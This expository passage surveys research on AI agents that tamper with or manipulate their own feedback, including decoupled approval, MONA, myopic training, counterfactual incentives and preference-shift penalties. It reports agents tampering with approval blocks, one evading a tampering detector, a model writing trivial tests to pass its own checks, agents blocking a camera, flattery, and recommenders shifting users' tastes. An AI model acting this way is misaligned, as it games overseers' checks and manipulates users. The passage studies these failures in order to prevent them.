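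The agent in the last row has nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so it probably knocks into them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than this agent did. But most of the improvement over standard training came from using approval and ignoring later scores, since ordinary approval alone reduced tampering from 78% to 18%. Agents trained with ordinary approval did not seek out the blocks, but they used any they came across while collecting apples.

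Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled examples to detect tampering. They penalized the agent when the detector indicated possible tampering, and ended the episode if it estimated the probability at above one half. The detector caught every episode with tampering when they tested it on an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. This agent tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

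Each result is an average over only two training runs, though tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs except under standard training. The approver is a bigger limitation. It was a neural network trained with access to the true rewards, so it could judge any action immediately. It was not designed to penalise tampering, which makes the result more impressive. But the agent could falsify only the blocks that carried the approver's scores and could not change the approver itself.

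Decoupling made no visible difference in a simpler task where agents collected good objects and avoided bad ones. The researchers trained the approver for that task to avoid tampering, and policy-gradient agents tampered in only 1% of episodes with or without decoupling, compared with 68% under standard training. Decoupling made a much clearer difference in 1,000 small, randomly generated worlds, where the decoupled agent earned more than 80% of the approver's return in every world and the agent trained on ordinary approval did so in 35% of them.

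### Actions that raise their own approval

The proof requires the distortion to be the same for every query. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, and say it does not hold even in REALab. It fails when an action is what they call self-aggrandizing, meaning that it raises the score only for queries about itself.

If flattery adds 10 points only when the user is asked about flattery, the score in the third row of the earlier table falls from 11 to 1 and the update falls from 5.5 to 0.5. The average update then becomes −1, so the assistant learns to flatter despite the decoupling.

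Whether training favours helping now depends on how often the assistant flatters at the start. If it flatters with probability q, a query about flattery gets an average bonus of 10q, because the bonus requires the assistant to have just flattered the user. Helping gets one point more in true approval, so training favours it as long as q is below 0.1. Under ordinary approval, flattery gets the full bonus every time the assistant tries it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling could still give guarantees where self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they leave the analysis to future work.

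This exception matters a great deal for an agent that can change what its user wants. The proof applies if an assistant makes its user more lenient about everything. But if it recommends a gardening book and she becomes a gardener, she will approve more of gardening books and perhaps less of novels. The recommendation has then raised her approval of similar recommendations, and asking her about an independently drawn book doesn't remove that effect. Decoupled approval therefore protects better against a user becoming more lenient overall than against a change in her tastes.

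A query can also distort the user's answer, for example through its framing, even if the agent never takes the action. If reading about flattery made the user give it 10 extra points, the average update would again be −2.25, the same as under ordinary training.

Language models offer a partial analogy. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied a model that influences the preference data used to train it, though they did not test decoupled approval. They first trained the model to answer prompts containing "can you" with either good answers that mentioned AI or poor answers that did not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it ranked the one without the word "AI" higher 79% of the time. But training on its rankings raised the share of answers containing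 "AI" from 19% to 100%.

The rankings did not show why one answer was better, so training rewarded the word along with the quality. The unwanted feature was part of the answer being judged, much as a self-aggrandizing action benefits from queries about itself. Sampling a separate answer to show the user would not have separated the word from the quality.

### What the approver has to know

Even without any distortion, decoupled approval is harder for the user to give than ordinary approval. The query is often about something the assistant didn't do, so she can't simply look at what it did and say whether she liked it. To rate an email it didn't send, for example, she has to imagine how the recipient would have replied.

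She also has to judge consequences that may be far off. The proof shows only that training follows her approval. The assistant will serve her well over time only if the action she approves of most at each step is also the best one in the long run.

Her scores must also allow for the agent's uncertainty. In Christiano's essay, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the others, Arthur will drive across, since that is 99% likely to be best. Hugh should instead give a very low score for driving onto a bridge that collapses and take off only a little for unnecessary caution.

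Larger actions can be easier for a person to judge. For example, she can judge where a robot should go more easily than which current to send to each motor. But one large action might include a whole plan for influencing her. Uesato and colleagues give this as a reason for decoupling even when the agent ignores later scores, since the agent could complete the tampering within a single action.

The number of judgements required is another obstacle. Most of the agents in the Unlock Door experiment trained for about 100 million steps, far more than a person could rate. Other methods that learn from approval need far fewer judgements. Uesato and colleagues cite agents that learned the Atari game Bowling or simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

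An approver may also judge an action by what a perfect agent would do next. The simulated approver did roughly this, although the agent it scored still made mistakes. A user might approve of starting a delicate negotiation because a skilled assistant could finish it, even though hers could not. Her scores ought to reflect what her own assistant would do next and change as it improves. Uesato and colleagues think people may find it unnatural to give feedback this way.

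## Rewarding one step at a time

Decoupled approval also ignores later scores, which can be enough to remove an incentive. The assistant that coaxes its user to expect less accepts ratings of 5 for four weeks to get 9s for the rest of the year. If training credits each week's behaviour only with that week's rating, coaxing earns 5 and conscientious work earns 7, so the assistant learns to work conscientiously.

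An agent's optimisation horizon is the number of steps of reward that count toward a decision. Researchers call an agent myopic if its horizon is one step. A designer can build a myopic agent without measuring the user's preferences or deciding which changes to them would be bad. But an agent meant to be myopic may not stay that way, and one that does may be of little use on tasks that need planning.

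### A short-sighted learner in a far-sighted training loop

An incentive can exist without a learner responding to it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would raise performance, and "hidden" if the learner would not learn to pursue it even with unlimited capacity and training. Coaxing would raise the total rating however the assistant was trained, so the incentive is present. One-step training is supposed to hide it, but changing the training algorithm can reveal it even if the reward stays the same.

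Krueger and colleagues built a small test for this, in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward at each step is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next step's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperation is the behaviour to avoid, because it represents giving up reward now to bring about a situation with higher reward later, as the coaxing assistant does. A myopic learner should always defect, and ordinary one-step learners nearly always learned to.

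The researchers then used population-based training, as in their recommender simulation, on groups of up to 1,000 such learners, repeatedly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still updated on one-step reward, but large populations with frequent selection often ended up mostly cooperating. Selection favours learners in the top row of the table, which are there because they cooperated earlier. A company could make the same mistake if it trained several one-step assistants and kept the version whose users were most satisfied after a year.

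The effect appeared even when selection took place after every step, so selecting on results over several steps cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperation because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and so tends to be earning more.

The same correlation can mislead a single learner. With a horizon of one and no population, Q-learning came to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a starting point chosen to make this possible. Because the agent usually repeats its last move, it learns about defecting mostly from steps that follow a defection, which earn −0.5, and about cooperating mostly from steps that follow cooperation, which earn 0.

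The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to another copy of the environment after each step. If a learner gives up reward at one step, the later benefit goes to a rival, which then looks better at the next selection. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy in time to benefit.

In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary one-step learners, except in a population of 10 with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. In the recommender simulation, swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift in users' interests. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuited to that setting because groups of users become less alike, and what works for one group may not work for another.

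### Adding a forecast to one-step reward

A myopic agent has no reason to take actions whose benefits come only later. For example, a myopic assistant planning a trip would not look up visa rules if the user rewarded only finished bookings. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", keeps the one-step training but adds a forecast to the reward.

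Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action aᵢ in state sᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σⱼ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ)]

where j runs over all later steps and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces the whole sum with a judgement made at step i:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, or a model trained to predict a person's judgement. A human overseer can approve of looking up visa rules because she sees that it will help, but the agent gets no extra credit if the trip turns out well for reasons she didn't foresee.

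The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high total reward through a strategy that its designers would not want and that needs at least two steps to succeed. For example, an agent might coax a user and then do careless work, where neither step would earn the high reward without the other. The method works even if the overseer does not recognise the strategy as bad, as long as she sees no particular merit in its first step.

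### Which variables keep a control incentive

In the causal diagram for ordinary training, the action leads to an immediate state, which leads to the next state, and so on to the end of the task. Each state has an arrow to a reward, and every reward is a utility node. A directed path therefore runs from the action through each state to a reward, so by the theorem on control incentives, the agent can have an incentive to control all of these states.

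MONA's diagram has the same chain of states but only two utility nodes, the immediate reward and the approval, which both depend on the immediate state. The later states and rewards still depend on the action, but no arrow leads from them to either utility node. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the agent has a control incentive on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward.

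If the user is the overseer, a MONA assistant has no incentive to make her a more lenient judge next month. But it still has an incentive to influence her state of mind while she judges the present step, because that is part of the immediate state. The theorem also depends on the diagram having no arrow from a later state to approval. If approval depended on any later state, a path would run through that state to a utility node, and the assistant would again have an incentive to control that state.

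### Writing tests and blocking a camera

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for a problem, which another copy of the model scored for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote a program, and its reward was mainly the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each training method ten times.

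Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the reward for the program also influence how the model learned to write tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's program called Python's sorting function. Ordinary training reached a higher measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on high-quality tests that neither model saw in training. The overseer's forecast was poor, since it ignored coverage, but that did not matter much because the MONA model had nothing to gain from exploiting this omission.

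The second experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. The researchers calculated approval as the future score that a well-behaved agent could expect from each position.

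With this approval and a horizon of one, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew under the same approval, agents blocked the camera more often. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with large errors there was a horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates for neural networks from the original study's public data:

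| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

An agent might avoid a hack only because it hasn't discovered it. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the behaviour.

### When approval depends on outcomes

Forecasting is difficult, so an overseer may prefer to see what happens. In another task with a language model, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the forecast with a trial run. After the agent's first step, a separate model that was no longer being trained finished the task, and the resulting score served as the approval for that step. Multi-step reward hacking returned. The agent could not coordinate with itself across steps, but it learned to write first steps that led the other model to complete the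 hack.

They rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| What the overseer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how she would finish the task herself after this action | Excludes good plans that she could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Excludes good plans whose point she cannot see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without mentioning that a hack produces it |
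| Finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses her score | The agent gains by nudging her into completing a hack unawares |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses its score | Allows any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and uses its score | Amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect that the second method will often be the right one. The fourth is the most worrying for an assistant that advises people, since its user normally finishes the task herself. Suppose the assistant helps her choose a course of study and receives approval based on how happy she is with her choice. It then has a reason to steer her towards a course she will be happy with, even though training rewards only one step.

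Heath tried to replace the exact approval used in the camera experiment with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that an action was part of intended behaviour and that it was part of a hack, and Heath used the first probability minus the second as the approval. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

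### What the method leaves in place

MONA does nothing about hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Another example is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear. If flattery wins approval for the reply that contains it, one-step training rewards it as readily as ordinary training does. Farquhar and colleagues, who give the sycophancy example, argue that people can detect single-step hacks more easily than multi-step ones, and they recommend handling them with other methods, such as giving the overseer AI help.

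That argument depends on how much a step contains. A step ends when the environment responds, so in a conversation it is usually one reply, but a long reply can contain every stage of an attempt to persuade the user. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately. For very capable systems this may be a severe restriction, and nobody knows how short the steps would have to be.

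Like the other designs, one-step training still allows side effects. For example, a flattering reply that wins approval today may leave the user more lenient tomorrow. Farquhar and colleagues consider hacks found by accident much less dangerous than hacks an agent has been optimised to find. They add that a model may pursue multi-step hacks because of a character it acquired elsewhere, and one-step training doesn't prevent this.

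MONA limits an agent's capability. In a game of Go, AlphaGo made a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A MONA agent would struggle to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. The agent can still do better than its overseer, however. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward an expert could expect after each action, a perfectly optimised MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. If approval reflects an optimal policy, the agent is optimal too. In 2025 they advised against using the method on the systems of that time, because people could still detect and patch most reward hacking.

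### How the horizon changes the value of influence

Designers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about lengthening the horizon under the real-time objective, which scores each step by the person's preferences at that step. Their model has a finite number of states and no randomness. The person has two possible sets of preferences, and one particular action permanently changes the first into the second. If the agent can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without the change, then for every sufficiently long horizon, all optimal policies change the person's preferences.

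Changing her preferences lowers the assistant's reward at first but raises it at every later step. The coaxing assistant gives up 2 points a week for four weeks, a total of 8, and then gains 2 points a week. Both policies have earned 56 points after eight weeks, and coaxing is ahead from then on. A designer who knew these numbers could set the horizon at seven weeks, but the theorem gives no maximum horizon for cases where nobody has measured them.

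A short horizon can also make some kinds of influence impossible. If changing someone's mind takes ten steps, an agent that trains on five-step episodes never gets to do it.

But an agent with a short horizon also ignores the long-term harm of influencing its user, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with clickbait. Clickbait brings more immediate reward than ordinary news, but it leaves the user disillusioned, and she then responds less to everything. Suppose that on each visit, a trusting user yields 3 points for news and 5 for clickbait, while a disillusioned user yields 1 for news and 0 for clickbait. An agent with a horizon of one visit shows the trusting user clickbait. An agent with a horizon of two does better to start with news, and if it makes a new plan at each visit, it never shows a trusting user clickbait. If it instead plans once for a fixed number of visits, it shows clickbait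 only on the last one.

Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to addict its users, which is rewarded only after many visits. A designer who changes the horizon to remove one kind of influence may therefore introduce another. Carroll and colleagues also construct an artificial case in which influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is odd.

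MONA's forecast is meant to account for the long-term harms that a one-step agent misses. With ten visits left, an overseer who foresaw the user's disillusionment would expect 30 more points after news but only 10 after clickbait, for totals of 33 and 15. An overseer who didn't foresee it would allow the clickbait.

Nothing that happens after the click affects a one-step agent's score, so the user's loss of trust is only a side effect, like Derek's unhappiness.

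## Influence that remains as a side effect

Redesigning an agent's objective changes what it is rewarded for, but its actions still affect users. In the causal diagram of a redesigned feed, no path leads from the user's opinions to the agent's utility, but the arrow from the posts to the user's opinions remains. If the agent shows a headline for some other reason, it affects those opinions as much as before.

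Some side effects are harmless. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* mentions that physical activity makes gym clothes dirty. An app rewarded for getting people to exercise gains nothing from the dirty clothes, but the better it works, the more laundry there will be. Someone who looked only at the laundry might think the app was aiming for it.

Removing the incentive can still make a real difference. Koen Holtman, who wrote *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, gives an example in a comment on Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's post *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). A feed suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one she doesn't click. She clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. She clicks on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it makes her click on every panda post after it. Five panda posts get 2 clicks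 on average and five cat posts get 0.97, so an ordinary feed shows pandas. A feed that uses her original opinions to predict clicks predicts only 0.66 for the pandas, so it shows cats.

But the feed can only choose among the posts it has. Holtman points out that if all of them change people's opinions about something, the user's opinions will change whichever posts the feed chooses. If the posts are stupid and viral enough, the user's opinions may even change in the same vicious cycle that the redesign was meant to stop.

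### When a model predicts from a stand-in

A more serious objection, from Armstrong and Gorman, is that the redesigned agent may keep choosing exactly the actions that the designers wanted to discourage. In their example, the publisher of a mobile game sells weapons to players, and an algorithm picks each new player's first opponent. The algorithm can pick a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon, a trick for which they cite a patent filing. The beginner loses, attributes the loss to the weapon and buys one.

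To remove the agent's incentive to change the player's preferences, the designers could score each match by what she would spend if she still ranked the weapons as she did before it. Suppose a longsword costs 5, a flashy sword costs 20, and she knows at the start that they are equally good. If she loses to the flashy sword, she overrates it and buys it, so an agent scored on her actual spending picks the opponent who carries it. Under the new scoring, both opponents score 5, because she would buy the longsword after either match if her ranking hadn't changed. The agent no longer has a reason to prefer the opponent with the flashy sword, but it may still pick that opponent because the scores are tied.

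Now suppose that the flashy weapon is a mace. Swords and maces take different skills, and a player starts to learn whichever skill she sees her opponent use. The match therefore changes what she knows as well as what she values:

| Opponent's weapon | Her ranking | The skill she picks up | What she spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Unchanged | Sword | 5 |
| Mace | Favours the mace | Mace | 20 |
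| Mace | Unchanged | Mace | Never observed |

The new objective depends on the last row, which describes a case that never happens. The agent's model predicts 5 for that row if it attributes her spending to her ranking, and 20 if it attributes her spending to her skills. Both models fit every match on record, so the data can't show which is right. With the second model, the agent picks the mace just as it did before the redesign. Putting her original ranking into the prediction changes nothing, because this model doesn't use her ranking.

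Armstrong and Gorman trace the failure to mutual information, which two variables share when knowing one tells you something about the other. A player's skills reveal which weapon she faced, and so how she now ranks the weapons. Her skills are a perfect stand-in for her ranking in every situation that occurs, and fail only in the hypothetical one used in the objective. Armstrong and Gorman expect this to be common, because an action that raises spending by changing someone's values usually has other consequences, which also correlate with high spending. Substituting the original values may weaken that correlation, but there is no general reason for it to disappear.

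A larger data set might include a few players who faced the mace and kept their original ranking, but such players are likely to be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. Suppose 998 of 1,000 players who face the mace change their ranking, and the other two are such artists. From those two, the agent would estimate that a player with an unchanged ranking spends 20 after facing the mace, so it would match everybody with a mace.

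This is consistent with the theorem on control incentives, which is about an agent that maximises its true score. The agent in the game maximises a learned estimate of that score, and nothing corrects the estimate in the one row that matters. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem in their recommender experiment because they could compute the baseline preferences in a simulation, which a company with only records of real people can't do.

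Holtman suggests treating the player's skills like her ranking, by also calculating the score as if she had learned nothing from the match. Both opponents then score 5 again. But the arrow from the match to her spending may include other routes. For example, an opponent who steals the loser's possessions makes her buy replacements. The designers could find these routes and exclude them from the score one by one, but the agent would get steadily worse at earning money, even by acceptable means. Holtman remarks that if the publisher is willing to go that far, picking opponents at random may be simpler.

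Armstrong and Gorman point to Armstrong's earlier designs, which base the imaginary situation on a random future event, like the coin toss in his counterfactual oracle. Nothing the agent does now carries information about how the coin will land, so nothing can serve as a stand-in for the result. A designer who wants to protect a person's preferences can't choose such an isolated variable, because preferences are connected to nearly everything else about her.

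### A new name and a second kind of incentive

Tom Everitt, who helped develop the definition of a control incentive, agreed in a comment on the post that an agent may still influence a variable without a control incentive, especially if the variable is statistically related to the agent's utility. The definition is meant to capture the agent's instrumental goals, the things it might bring about for the sake of something else. To make this clearer, he and his co-authors had renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive". *Agent Incentives* explains that control of the variable is a tool for achieving utility.

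Armstrong thought the problem was worse than Everitt's reply suggested, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Everitt granted that there might be some subtleties there.

Armstrong seems to be right that the mace differs from the gym clothes. The app would recommend the same exercise even if clothes never got dirty. In the game's records, players who faced a mace tended to spend heavily because facing it changed their rankings, and the agent picks the mace because of those records. If the match had never changed anyone's ranking, the records would show players buying longswords, and the agent would have nothing to gain from the mace. The new name makes the definition harder to misread, but a designer who learns a model from past behaviour still needs a way to find out what the model is using.

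Holtman prefers to say that these designs "suppress" an incentive instead of removing it. He also distinguishes direct from indirect incentives. Deleting a path from the diagram eliminates a direct incentive, but indirect ones may remain along other paths.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, a later version of Carey and colleagues' paper, adds the concept of impact incentives. These indicate which variables an agent will affect, "intentionally or otherwise", so they include influence that serves no purpose of the agent's. For example, a feed with a path-specific objective may show post B because it would earn more clicks even if users' opinions stayed the same. If post B also changes those opinions, the feed has an impact incentive on them but no instrumental control incentive.

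An agent can have an impact on a variable only if a path leads from its decision to that variable, but the path need not continue to a utility node. Designs that change only the objective therefore can't rule out an impact incentive on the user's opinions. To rule it out, the designers would have to stop the posts from affecting her opinions. Carroll and colleagues' definition of an incentive for influence is similarly broad, though it compares the agent's policy with doing nothing.

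### How easily opinions move

All of these designs depend on the delicate state being stable. Whether people's opinions are stable is an empirical question, and two large studies from 2026 come close to testing it.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and then rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. Across the first two experiments, AI systems moved participants about 14 points towards the position the AI argued for, compared with people who chatted about something non-political. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved participants about 8 points. Of the participants who began by opposing the position,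 48% supported it after talking to an AI.

The effect mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement again five to ten months later, 2,782 did. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, AI raised far more for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

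Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to daily use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first got a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second got an ordinary chatbot, and the third got the ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

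Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Karthik Tadepalli makes a related argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), finding no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies even though political campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to these systems.

The 1-point result does not establish that opinions are stable, even though a chatbot that isn't trying to persuade might be expected to change minds even less than one that tried for eight weeks. In both studies, the researchers instructed the AI to persuade, so the results measure how manipulable people's views are, not whether those views stay the same when nobody is trying to change them. The covert chatbot could also argue only when its topic came up, so the small effect may partly reflect a lack of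 opportunities.

The choice of comparison groups matters even more. Velez and colleagues compare the covert chatbot with an ordinary one. If eight weeks with any chatbot changed people's views as a side effect, the change would appear in both groups and cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise compare persuasion with a neutral chat. To measure stability, researchers would have to compare people who use an ordinary assistant with people who use none, and look at many opinions, since an unintended effect could affect any of them.

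Two other points in Hackenburg and colleagues' paper suggest caution. They cite earlier research in which ordinary exchanges with general-purpose chatbots shifted people's political views. They also find that an AI's persuasiveness depends largely on how many checkable claims it makes. The AI made about 37 per conversation, but when they limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

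A helpful assistant also gives people a lot of information quickly. If the quantity of information is what changes people's views, an assistant could change them without trying to, in whatever direction its selection of facts leans. This is an inference, since the AI systems in the study chose their facts in order to persuade. The effect of a single conversation may almost disappear after ten months, but many people talk to an assistant every day, which could renew the influence before it fades.

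### Penalising the shift itself

If a delicate state isn't stable, designers can try to limit influence directly, even when it is only a side effect. Carroll and colleagues did this in their 2022 recommender study by penalizing changes in users' preferences. The penalty requires designers to predict preferences and choose a standard for judging how they change.

To make the predictions, Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on records of what a recommender showed people and what they picked. Nobody can record preferences directly, so the network estimates them from a user's history. A fixed formula, called the choice model, then turns these estimates into the probability that the user picks each item she sees next. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match people's actual choices. To predict how a new recommender would affect a user, the designers let it make a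 recommendation, draw her choice from the predicted probabilities, add that choice to her history and repeat.

The study lists a few "safe" courses that a user's preferences could take and treats departures from them as suspect, rather than defining which changes are bad. In one, her preferences stay as they were at the start. In another, they develop as they would have if she had seen random recommendations. Ideally, this second standard would describe a person who could see all available content and choose freely from it, but no data on such a person exist. With random recommendations, the recommender at least doesn't choose what she sees.

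The training objective then scores every item the user picks three times. If xₜ describes the item and u the preferences that value it, the total is

Σₜ (xₜ · uₜ + xₜ · u₀ + xₜ · vₜ)

where uₜ is what she prefers at that moment, u₀ is what she preferred at the start, and vₜ is what she would have preferred after random recommendations. An ordinary engagement objective has only the first term. A recommender can raise that term by changing her tastes, but it then tends to lose on the other two, because her new favourites are worth little to the person she used to be.

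Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose real preferences they could check. These users drift towards tastes that they expect the recommender to satisfy. In some regions of taste their choices are also more predictable, so a recommender earns more from users who move there. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users, with recommenders that trained directly on these users:

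| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences after random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but its recommendations scored slightly below zero when judged by users' initial preferences. With the penalty, they scored 6.21. Carroll and colleagues call the drop in engagement slight, though a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, which a company would probably notice.

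The one-step recommender in the first row changed its users' preferences, even though a recommender that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to change them for later reward. It shifted them in the same direction as the long-term recommender did, but less. Its recommendations scored 5.71 under the users' changed preferences and only 1.99 under their original ones.

A real company would have only the network's predictions to train on. When Carroll and colleagues trained long-term recommenders on the network instead of on the simulated users, the penalised recommender reached a true sum of 15.52 and the unpenalised one reached 3.36. The network's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17, so it overestimated the sum for the harmful, unpenalised recommender by a factor of about two but still ranked the two correctly.

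The penalty brings back a control incentive, though for a gentler purpose than before. The user's choices depend on her current preferences, so a causal path runs from the recommendations through her preferences to all three scores. This gives the recommender an incentive to keep her close to the two standards, so that she keeps choosing things her initial self would have valued. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system designed only to minimise departures from her initial preferences would actively try to keep her the same. They describe combining the scores as a way to hedge their bets. Because no list of safe courses is complete, the penalty will also discourage some changes that would have been good for her.

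The experiment's setup favoured the method. Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to change people, which recommenders may not do in every setting. Designers also have to supply the choice model. The network's estimates held up when that model was somewhat wrong, but real preferences also depend on people's beliefs about the world, which the simulation left out.

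### Forbidding influence, or requiring every self to agree

An agent penalized for influencing its user can still do so when the reward outweighs the penalty. Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider two stricter rules, both of which compare the system with one that does nothing. They require an option that counts as doing nothing, and an assistant that has to present a choice may not have one.

The first rule, constrained real-time reward, lets each moment's preferences judge that moment but admits only policies that leave the course of those preferences untouched:

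maximise E[Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ)], subject to P(θ₀, …, θₙ₋₁ | π) = P(θ₀, …, θₙ₋₁ | inaction)

An assistant that books someone's usual train can satisfy the rule if the booking doesn't change her preferences. But the two sets of probabilities have to be equal, so the rule forbids recommending the gardening book even if it has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of making its reader a gardener. The rule also rules out helping people change for the better.

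Bob's case shows how little influence can remain. Exposure changes him from the next step on, so the constraint rules it out at every step except the last, when he would change only after the scoring had finished. The constraint allows exposure at that last step, but Bob is still his ordinary self then and scores it at −100. The best remaining policy is to leave him alone throughout.

That outcome looks right for Bob, but in other cases influence is what makes a system useful. The second rule, unambiguous desirability, is meant to let such influence through. It accepts a policy π if

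E[Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ) | π] ≥ E[Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ) | inaction] for every reachable θ

A policy passes only if, taken from beginning to end, it ranks no lower than inaction (having no system at all) under every set of preferences that the person could come to hold. A policy that passes may still change her preferences.

Suppose the woman on the train has two possible sets of preferences. As a novel reader she would give the gardening book 4, as a gardener she would give it 9, and both would give 0 to having nothing to read. The assistant may recommend the book because both versions of her prefer it to nothing, even though it would make her a gardener. Constrained real-time reward would forbid that recommendation. Inaction is always acceptable too, because the test compares each policy with inaction. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a condition to stop the assistant from choosing inaction unnecessarily.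 If one acceptable policy is better than another for some version of the person and worse for none, the assistant must not choose the other. The researchers call the combined objective ParetoUD.

For Bob, however, the second rule is as restrictive as the first. The two versions of him judge three steps as follows:

| Times the system exposes him | Ordinary Bob's total | Conspiracy theorist's total |
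|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −300 |
| 1 | −80 | −100 |
| 2 | −190 | 100 |
| 3 | −300 | 300 |

Ordinary Bob loses 110 points from each exposure, while the conspiracy theorist gains 200. Ordinary Bob therefore vetoes any policy with even a small probability of exposure, which leaves only inaction. Inaction would still be the only option if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system started and asked for more exposure. Diana's two selves give the same scores as Bob's, so her personal trainer could never nudge her to work out, even though she is glad of the nudges once she has some energy.

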